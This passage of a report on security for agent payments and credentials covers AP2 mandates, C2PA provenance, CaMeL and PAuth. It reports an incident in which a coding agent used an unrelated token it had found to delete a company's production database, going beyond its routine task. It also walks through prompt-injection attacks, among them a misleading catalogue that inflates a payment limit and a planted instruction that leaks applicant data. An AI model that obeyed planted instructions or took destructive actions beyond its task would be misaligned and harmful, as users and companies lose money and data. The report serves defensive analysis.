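In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied replay in the first version of AP2. They worried about ordinary software behaviour as well as thieves, because agents retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, and debugging logs can contain usable mandates.

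They built a verifier in Python and simulated agents sending it mandates. The baseline checked only signatures and expiry, which is how they read AP2's requirements at the time. They added two defences, separately and together. One compared a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with a hash in the mandate. The other accepted each mandate's nonce only once.

The baseline stopped none of the attacks. The context check stopped mandates used in the wrong setting but not repeated use in the right one. The single-use record stopped repeated use but not a first use in the wrong setting, because it only checks whether a mandate has been used before. Together they stopped every attack, and checking a mandate took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second.

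These perfect scores mostly show that each check does what its designers intended. The context hash, as printed, joins its four values without marking where each ends, so it has the same collision problem as "anna17" in the refund example. Lan and colleagues say their verifier needs no change to AP2's mandates, but it depends on a context hash inside them.

The paper's storage estimate doesn't apply to open mandates either. The verifier keeps each nonce for only 60 seconds, but Alice's mandate lasts four days. In a 10-second test at 10,000 requests a second, the record of nonces reached about 12 megabytes, or roughly 120 bytes a request. Keeping four days of nonces at that rate would take about 415 gigabytes. A payment network could easily store that, but it is far more than the paper's estimate of "several megabytes".

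Version 0.2 largely deals with attacks that use a mandate in the wrong setting, since the merchant must now compare the checkout hash. A mandate could still be used more than once wherever the payment companies don't keep a record of its use.

### A $50 camera with an $80 limit

Every check so far assumes that the open mandate contains what Alice asked for. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make it contain something else. They examined version 0.2 in five kinds of deployment, from a single shopping agent to a marketplace, and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high risk and demonstrated all eight in five attacks on a test system they built.

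In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, and one of them compares each draft mandate with the user's request. A careless update has told it to accept differences that the context seems to justify. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
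2. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
3. The agent drafts an open payment mandate with a limit of $80 and no list of payees.
4. The trusted surface presents both as normal room for the checkout, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the agent signs.

The merchant changed the conditions before the user signed them, so no signature is forged and no condition fails. Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to show the exact limit, flag a missing payee list and reject any limit above the user's own. For that last check, the trusted surface must have the user's original limit of $50. A misled agent could supply the wrong figure, so the user would have to enter the limit directly on the trusted surface.

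Another attack uses a field for fraud warnings. AP2's documentation puts this field in the payment mandate and has the trusted surface collect the data, but in the sample code the agent fills it in and nobody checks where the data came from. Someone with a stolen card can therefore run their own agent and write in the field that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. In a third attack, a web address with the digit 1 in place of the letter l makes the agent fall back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer replay defences.

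Debi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an earlier red-team study of version 0.1. As Aviv and colleagues summarise it, malicious content made a shopping agent change its product rankings and leak user data, even though the mandates were signed.

The camera attack works only if several things go wrong at once, including the user approving an $80 limit for a $50 camera. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against real shoppers. The risk ratings are at least consistent, since eight outside experts each scored a sample of the threats and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original.

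### Narrow and broad mandates

Alice can prevent some of this by signing narrower mandates, but then the agent needs her to sign more often. The table assumes somebody enforces single use.

| Alice signs for | She has to come back if | The worst a misled agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact basket at $113 | Anything changes | Buy a basket she has already seen |
| Two models, two shops, under $120 | Both models sell out or stay too expensive | Pay $119.99 for shoes on sale at $113 |
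| Anything from two shops, under $120 | Neither shop has anything suitable | Buy the wrong thing |
| Anything from anyone, under $120 | Almost never | Pay $119.99 to a fraudulent shop |

The second row looks like the best choice for shoes, because the products exist when Alice signs. It suits other purchases less well. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The tickets may not have product numbers yet, and no standard condition expresses "near the stage". The developers could define a new condition, but any verifier that didn't support it would have to refuse the purchase.

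A merchant that can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions can return an error and ask the user to approve the final basket. This is safe, but the tickets may be gone by then. AP2 also recommends the shortest practical expiry, which limits how long an attacker has to mislead the agent but not how much the agent can spend in that time. Even approving the exact basket protects Alice only if she reads it, and people often approve prompts without much care.

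### Mastercard Agent Pay

Card networks have their own schemes. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025. An agent must register and pass verification before it can make payments on Mastercard's network. It then pays with an "agentic token", a changing digital credential tied to an individual user.

Agent Pay therefore first establishes which agents to trust, whereas AP2 tries to limit what even an untrusted agent can do. Registration helps the network exclude fraudulent agents, but a misleading catalogue can still deceive a registered agent. A token tied to Alice shows whose money the agent is spending, and a mandate also records what she agreed to buy.

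The two approaches can work together. Under AP2, the credential provider can show the network Alice's payment mandate and receive a token limited to that purchase. Mastercard has worked with Google on a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, which The Paypers describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

### What is in use

More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But when Aviv and colleagues did their study, published in August 2026, there was no complete public deployment, not even a prototype, and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol.

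Shops may get AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's standard for catalogues and checkouts, which offers AP2 as an extension. UCP requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature, so whoever signs the mandate signs the merchant's exact offer. PYMNTS's *Google Debuts 'Universal' Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in January that UCP would soon power purchases in Google's AI search and its Gemini app. In September, however, Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) reported that only 26 sites had adopted it. Sites can use UCP without AP2's mandates, so fewer may use both.

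The protocol could also change before many shops adopt it. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that two of the alliance's working groups are using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for new standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group.

### Who pays for a purchase nobody wanted

If the agent buys something Alice didn't want and every signature is valid, it is still unclear who bears the loss. Vorniceanu wrote in January 2026 that the industry had yet to work out rules on liability. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but does not specify how to resolve them, so the card networks, the banks that issue the cards and, in the end, the courts must decide.

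That evidence would help with some disputes. If shoes.example charged $130, the mandates would show that it had exceeded Alice's limit. If she had bought the shoes and then denied it, her signature would be evidence against her, provided she had signed with her own key. If the agent's company had signed for her, the dispute might depend on that company's records.

The evidence is much less helpful to someone whose agent was misled. In the camera case, the user's mandate permits $80 and the merchant's checkout charges $80, so the signed record supports the merchant who caused the problem. The user would have to prove what the catalogue contained when the agent read it, and the mandates don't include that text. The agent's developer might have logged it, but could also be liable and so has little reason to volunteer it.

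For a marketplace purchase, the mandate may name the marketplace but not the seller who set the terms. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep mandates and receipts, and Aviv and colleagues warn that rules on deleting personal data could require companies to delete the evidence before a dispute begins.

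## Signed provenance on AI-generated content

A *Content Credential* travels with a picture, video or document so that anyone who receives the file can check where it came from, whereas a payment mandate concerns only the few companies that handle one purchase. The Content Credentials standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three other organisations founded in February 2021. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists version 2.4 as current in July 2026.

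A signed provenance credential can be good evidence that an AI system made a picture. It doesn't show that the person posting the picture has permission to use it or is describing it honestly.

### Signing and checking one picture

Suppose the shop wants a picture of a burning kettle for a page about kitchen safety, and has an image generator make one. The generator's software adds a *manifest*, which is the technical name for a Content Credential. In simplified form it contains:

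```
Assertions
  actions        created, source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
  hard binding   SHA-256(the file, leaving out the manifest)

Claim
  generator      "Example Image Studio 3.0"
  created        hash of each assertion above

Claim signature
  Sign(signer's private key, claim)
  certificate and time-stamp
```

The *assertions* are statements about the picture. The source type in the first assertion is the label C2PA's implementation guidance uses for the output of a trained model. The *claim* lists a hash of each assertion, so one signature over the claim protects them all. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification (C2PA, 2026) requires an ordinary manifest to have exactly one *hard binding*, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to this file alone.

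The manifest is stored inside the file it describes, so it can't include a hash of the whole file. The software gets around this as follows:

1. It reserves space in the file for the manifest.
2. It hashes the rest of the file and writes the result into the hard binding.
3. It hashes the assertions, lists those hashes in the claim and signs the claim.
4. It asks an independent authority to sign the time.
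5. It writes the finished manifest into the reserved space.

Someone could still alter bytes that the hash leaves out, so the specification requires the software to make sure that no such change can affect how other programs interpret the picture.

A visitor to the shop's website can download the picture and open it in a checking tool, which does roughly this:

1. It finds the latest manifest in the file.
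2. It checks the signature, the time-stamp and the status of the signer's certificate.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
4. It hashes the file without the manifest and compares the result with the hard binding.

If Bob moves the manifest to a different picture, the last check fails. If he changes the hash to match his picture, the third check fails, and if he then updates the claim, the signature check fails.

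The tool can report the credential as "valid" or "trusted". "Valid" means only that the signature and hashes are correct, so Bob could make his own certificate, sign a false manifest with it and still get "valid". A "trusted" result also requires the signer's certificate to come from an authority on C2PA's Trust List.

### What the signer vouches for

If the shop crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest with a new hash. It should keep the old manifest as a record of the earlier version. The program may remove some details from the old manifest, such as a location, but it must record the removal. It must not remove the list of actions, which records the picture's AI origin.

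The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the file. The specification separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones that came from elsewhere, such as text a person typed. The signer also isn't responsible for the accuracy of a GPS position in a photograph's ordinary metadata, even if the hash covers it. A valid signature can therefore cover a false statement, as in the refund example.

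The core standard also identifies the tool, not its user. According to slides by C2PA (2024), the coalition removed references to human and organisational identity from the specification to concentrate on "The How not the Who". The Creator Assertions Working Group took over that work, and its *Identity Assertion* describes an addition that lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a file. The shop could use it to show that it had commissioned the picture.

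### A genuine picture with a false caption

Bob now posts the unaltered picture on a forum with the caption "My kettle from this shop caught fire". Every check succeeds, as it should, because the manifest correctly records that a model generated the picture. The signature doesn't cover the caption, which is outside the file. Readers may believe Bob unless they open the credential and learn that the fire isn't real.

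A signed provenance manifest has no intended holder. An access token bound to Alice would fail if Bob presented it, but rejecting Bob's copy of a manifest would defeat the manifest's purpose. Each manifest has a unique identifier, but there is no reason for a checking tool to reject one that it has already processed, since thousands of people may check the same picture.

A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful, whereas a C2PA manifest is meant to let people check a picture years later. The manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires, unless it has a time-stamp that lets a verifier check later whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

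A chain of manifests resembles a chain of delegation tokens, but it only records the edits made to a picture and doesn't limit what the next person can do with it.

### Stripped manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Someone passing off an AI-generated picture as a photograph wants to remove its manifest, whereas a thief wants to keep a stolen token. Removing the manifest is easy, because a screenshot copies the picture without it. The payments service refuses to pay a refund if Bob has removed the tag from the approval, but if he removes the manifest from the kettle picture, it looks like the many other pictures that never had one.

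Websites also remove manifests accidentally. *Implement Content Credentials (C2PA) Without Breaking Your Pipeline*, a guide for practitioners, warns that image resizers, format converters and thumbnail tools strip metadata by default and still report success. C2PA gives a similar warning about re-exporting files, but its deployment guidance has no figures on how often manifests are lost.

That guidance is to treat files without a valid credential cautiously, which is hard while so many tools don't sign their output. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, though other products use the standard without having taken them. Platforms have some interest in getting more tools to sign their output. LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

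A *soft binding* can help someone find a lost manifest by identifying the picture by its appearance instead of its exact bytes. There are two main kinds. An invisible *watermark* is a small amount of data hidden in the picture, and it can survive a screenshot. A *fingerprint* is a value computed from the picture's visible content, so the generator doesn't have to hide anything. Both require someone to keep a copy of the manifest in a searchable database.

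Suppose Bob posts a screenshot of the burning kettle. A checking tool reads the watermark, looks it up in the database and finds the original manifest. The hard binding in that manifest won't match the screenshot because the bytes have changed. The tool has found the history of a picture that appears to be the same, and the viewer has to decide whether the differences matter.

A soft binding can lead a lookup to the wrong manifest, because someone can remove some watermarks or copy them onto other pictures. Fingerprints match near duplicates, which might include a version with the shop's logo added to the kettle. A hard binding rejects that version, but also a harmless smaller copy. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one, and recommends combining the manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint.

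### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

A picture can have a correct hash and signature even if the signer should never have signed it. Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6III camera through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, who owned one of the cameras, found that its multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would mix signed and unsigned pictures and sign the result as authentic.

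Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Horshack then made an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane and got a Z6III to sign it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that this picture also passed validation.

Horshack got the camera to sign an image it had not photographed, using the camera's own key, without stealing a key or breaking the signature. This is more useful to a forger than removing a label, because the false picture now has evidence in its favour.

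Suspending the service only prevented new users from installing certificates. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. But revocation works only if verifiers check for it, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the falsified pictures.

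Time-stamps make revocation harder to apply in Nikon's case. Under C2PA's design, a verifier checks whether a certificate was valid when the signer used it, which protects honest photographers if the certificate later expires. But the same Nikon certificates could have signed real photographs and fakes in the same week. Rejecting everything signed with them would also reject the real photographs, while accepting signatures from before the revocation may let in the fakes.

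C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025, is supposed to make such faults less common. Approved products must meet security requirements, and the signer's certificate records the level they reached. But the authority judges that level when it issues the certificate, so the certificate can't reflect a fault discovered later.

### Evidence for a person to weigh

Checking a credential shows whether the record is well formed and unaltered, and whether the signer is on a known list. In a September 2025 reply to its critics, C2PA (2025) said that a credential does not establish whether the recorded history is true. It also said that credentials complement fact-checking, media literacy and software that detects fakes, but are not a cure-all for misinformation.

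This is a reasonable defence for a newsroom. An editor who receives a signed photograph can consider the credential together with the photographer's account, the weather that day and other pictures of the event. One more piece of evidence is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. An "AI-generated" label is probably the more reliable kind, because few people want to attach one falsely. (Someone trying to discredit a real photograph might, for instance by making a small AI edit and letting the editing program record it.)

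The defence is less convincing for the public, who may think "trusted" describes the picture when it refers only to the signer. It also doesn't help a payments service, which can't weigh evidence as an editor does and has to either pay or refuse.

### Making a signed output serve as an approval

Version 2.3 also allows a manifest to be embedded in plain text, using characters that don't show on the screen. The shop's assistant could therefore write "approve refund of 80 pounds" and attach a signed manifest. If Bob copied the text with its hidden characters, the hash would match and the signer would still be trusted. A payments service that accepted this as permission would pay Bob, as in the first refund example.

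To prevent this, the shop would have to add most of the fields from that example:

| Field | What the manifest has | What a refund approval needs |
|---|---|---|
| User | The signer, often a tool's maker | Alice's account, compared with the login |
| Session | Nothing | Her chat, compared with the current connection |
| Audience | Nothing, since anyone may check it | The name of the payments service |
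| Task | A list of what happened to the file | The order and the amount to pay |
| Nonce | A unique identifier | A record of identifiers already used |
| Expiry | The time of signing, if time-stamped | A deadline |

C2PA lets developers define their own assertions, so the shop could put these values under the existing signature. They would have to be "created" assertions, because C2PA attributes only those to the signer. The payments service would need its own code to compare the values with its records, because a general checking tool has no record of who is logged in to the shop. If the shop used a new type of data box for the fields, other software would have to skip it.

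The payments service would also need a different list of signers. C2PA's Trust List helps a verifier decide whose statements about a file's history to accept. An image generator can be on that list without having authority to spend the shop's money. For refunds, the service should accept only signatures made with the key the shop uses to approve them.

It would be simpler for the shop to issue an ordinary refund approval and keep the manifest as a separate record. If the approval depended on a particular file, such as a photograph of the broken kettle, it could include the file's hash, much as a payment mandate includes the hash of a checkout.

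## When the rightful holder is tricked into using its own credential

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built an office assistant out of three GPT-5.2 agents and asked it to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The assistant sent Julie the summary, then emailed it to the outside address.

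This was a laboratory test, but a real email service would have had no reason to reject the request. It would have come from the right user's account, in a live session, with a token issued for that service and a fresh proof made with the right private key. These checks all pass when the agent that legitimately holds the credential makes the harmful call.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much different tokens help in this situation. Five small language models worked on tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read material that contained planted instructions. The experiment recorded each model's next tool call once, then sent that same call to the service with each kind of token, so any difference in the outcome came from the token and not from randomness in the model.

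The first token had a valid signature, audience, subject, task name and expiry, but no limit on actions or resources. With this token, 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of valid decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. When the token also listed the permitted actions and resources, the models still chose harmful calls, but the service refused all of them.

DPoP couldn't improve on a result that was already zero. Hagverdiyev didn't test it with the broad token, where it would probably have made no difference. The broad token included a task name, but this didn't help because it was only a label and set no limits.

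These are close to ideal conditions for a narrow token, because Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions and resources by hand for each of 128 scenarios, and every attack needed an action or resource outside that list. A token that allowed only one Slack message to Julie would have stopped the applicant leak too, but somebody would have had to work out that limit before the agent started.

### PocketOS: a token made for web domains

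An agent can misuse a credential even when no attacker is involved. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

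To do this it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data. A single request wiped the live database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's API treated it like any other. But he disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. He says that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

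A token that worked only in the staging environment would have saved the database. But a token for managing a live website's domains may need access to the live environment. Apart from OAuth, which Railway offers for outside applications, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there, so one with live access could probably still have deleted the database. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well as by environment and resource, and a limit to domain changes would have matched what he made the token for. Tying the token to a private key would have helped only if the agent couldn't also find the key.

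Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it lists the safety rules it broke. A model writes such a confession afterward, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But it does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions and didn't prevent the call. Crane concludes that the service has to enforce such rules itself.

At first PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old backup. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by 30 April both companies said the data had been restored. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. Being able to undo a deletion helps whatever its cause, including causes that no check on a token could detect.

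### CaMeL: tying each value to its source

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls what goes into each tool call and leaves the agent's credentials unchanged. It uses two models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program before seeing any emails, files or web pages. The *quarantined* model reads that outside material but has no tools, and can only return values for the program to use, such as a name or an address. Ordinary software, the *interpreter*, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

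The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send "budget.pdf" to her accountant Carol, at the address in Carol's latest email. The privileged model might write:

```
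email = latest_email(from = "Carol")
addr  = ask_quarantined("Find Carol's address", email)
doc   = open_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(to = addr, attachment = doc)
```

Carol's email happens to include a message forwarded from Bob, in which he has hidden a line saying that documents for Carol should now go to him. The quarantined model falls for it and returns Bob's address. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter has these records:

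```
addr   content   "bob@elsewhere.example"
       sources   Carol's email, quarantined model

doc    content   the budget
       sources   Alice's files
       readers   Alice, "carol@accounts.example"

Policy for send_email
  allow if "to" came from Alice's own request
  allow if "to" is a permitted reader of the attachment
  otherwise deny
```

The interpreter refuses to send the budget because the address came from an email and Bob isn't a permitted reader of the budget. The attack fails even though it fooled a model and the assistant's email token is still valid. If Alice had typed Carol's address herself, the program would have contained it from the start, and Bob's text couldn't have changed it.

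Here is what the same program and policy would do with other emails:

| What the email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to delete Alice's files | Nothing, because the program has no step that deletes files |
| The address of a colleague who may also read the budget | The budget goes to the wrong person |
| Carol's genuine new address | The policy refuses, and Alice has to confirm the address |

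CaMeL can't distinguish Carol's honest change of address from Bob's false one, and it depends on someone keeping the list of permitted readers correct. But it is more precise than a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email at all, a planted instruction can still cause sensitive data to be sent in a plausible message.

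### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL blocks attacks well, but it also prevents some ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

That comparison may understate CaMeL's performance, because the rival system's developers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their own set-up, and small details of the set-up matter a lot. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding a description of every output format.

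CaMeL reduced task success less with newer models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because the agent learned partway through that it needed an extra step, which its program didn't allow for.

The same rigidity would probably have protected PocketOS. A program written for a routine staging job would have had no step for deleting a volume, so the agent would have stopped at the credential mismatch with its work unfinished. (This assumes that the program didn't include a general command line.)

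CaMeL also uses more computing. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

All three agents in the applicant test were running CaMeL, so its failure there needs explaining. The first agent's program pasted the summary, planted text included, into its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, and its privileged model wrote a program with an extra email in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately:

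```
Before   notify("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
After    notify("Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
                data = { summary })
```

The interpreter now rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps its record when it passes to the next agent. On AgentDojo, adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new version. Without CaMeL, the average covers large differences between models, with a rate of 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks have beaten every leading model.

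These tests ran with no policies, so the results are evidence for the fixed program, not for the records of sources and readers. The interpreter's records also have a known gap. If an untrusted value decides which branch of a program runs, the interpreter may still label the result as trusted.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "resolve or escalate the incident ticket before finishing". In another successor to CaMeL, Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program against such rules before it runs, and ask the model to repair it if it fails the check.

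*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the method to agents that work by clicking on a screen. Their programs need branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to trigger a click that the program already allows. The strictest defence has one model check the page's code and another check the screenshot. One attack got past both, and the whole system used 6.57 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent.

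### Can a token carry a purpose?

CaMeL's policies are general rules, but some researchers think the authorization itself should specify what the user asked for. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that OAuth normally lets a bank grant an agent permission to "transfer money" but not to "transfer $100 to Bob". A spending limit doesn't solve this, because an agent with a $500 limit could pay $499 when the user asked for $100. More detailed permissions don't solve it either, because some amounts aren't known until the agent has started work.

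Their design, PAuth, sends the user's request to every service involved. Suppose Alice writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase uses a language model to translate this into code, and ordinary software derives from the code the one call that Chase should expect:

```
Chase.transfer(from = Alice, to = Citi,
               amount = Citi.getBalance(Alice) / 4)
```

Citi signs both the balance it returns and a record of how that balance was produced. If the balance is $400, Chase will accept a payment of $100 to Citi but reject $101 to Citi or $100 to anyone else. The signed record lets Chase check where the number came from without trusting the agent, whereas CaMeL keeps its records inside the agent's own software.

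Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or a payee. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It allowed all 100 tasks when the wording was complete, but only 71 as originally worded. The other 29 were vague or referred to something such as a file, so PAuth asked the user about them.

Other designs put less of the purpose into the token. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses a trained model to infer the necessary permissions from the wording of a request, and puts them in tokens that, like macaroons, a holder can only narrow. If the model infers too many permissions, the token grants the extra ones too. *AgentCap* (2026) signs a declared intent along with the agent, action, resource and session. But as described, the check before each call compares only the agent, action and resource with the request,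 and also looks at expiry, revocation and the number of calls left. Unless something also compares the intent with the call, the intent is only a label, like the task name in Hagverdiyev's broad token.

The opposing view is that a request usually doesn't contain the limits a token would need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that users state a goal and the agent works out the steps as it goes. For instance, an assistant preparing a report could process the records itself or send them to an outside service. The user gets the report either way, but using the outside service discloses the records to another company, and the user may never have thought about that difference.

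Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide some evidence that this matters. They sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that planted instructions succeeded far more often when the user left the action itself open, as in "do what the email says". They add that people typically leave at least some details to the agent. It is therefore hardest to write a purpose into a token for the tasks where these attacks succeed most often.

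On this view, a service or runtime has to take into account where the content behind a call came from. Surapani and colleagues want it to check, at each call, both who passed authority to whom and where the information came from. A delegation token records only the first. CaMeL handles Bob's case using the second, without anyone having to decide exactly what Alice meant.

Sharma and colleagues reply that vague language is a separate problem. OAuth grants too much access even when the request is clear. If a request isn't clear, PAuth blocks the call and prompts the user, who usually just has to answer an extra question. They also suggest that the agent fill in missing details before it submits the task, and that the user confirm the result.

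That suggestion seems to be the weakest part of their case. If the assistant reads Bob's planted address in Carol's email and writes it into the task, every service will then ensure the budget goes to Bob. PAuth assumes that the user reads each task carefully before submitting it. That review was also the last protection for the buyer who approved an $80 limit for a $50 camera.

There is also a good argument for human review of each call, since only Alice knows what she wanted. Sharma and colleagues respond that 44 of their 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so she would have to check intermediate values she never specified, which is harder than reading one sentence at the start. This is a fair point, given how often people approve actions that go beyond the task, but the PAuth tests measured what the services accepted, not what people noticed.

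Source tracking can also miss harmful actions. No one planted an instruction to delete PocketOS's database, so a record of untrusted sources might have had nothing to flag. PAuth would probably have refused the deletion, because the routine staging job didn't require it.

The evidence favours PAuth's approach for short, complete requests such as payments, and CaMeL's for open-ended ones such as "deal with my inbox". A company could use both, and Sharma and colleagues expect general data-flow rules to run alongside PAuth. The service would still have to keep sessions separate, because PAuth authorises an agent and not a particular session. Otherwise, an agent could replay a $100 payment that Alice authorised in one session in another.
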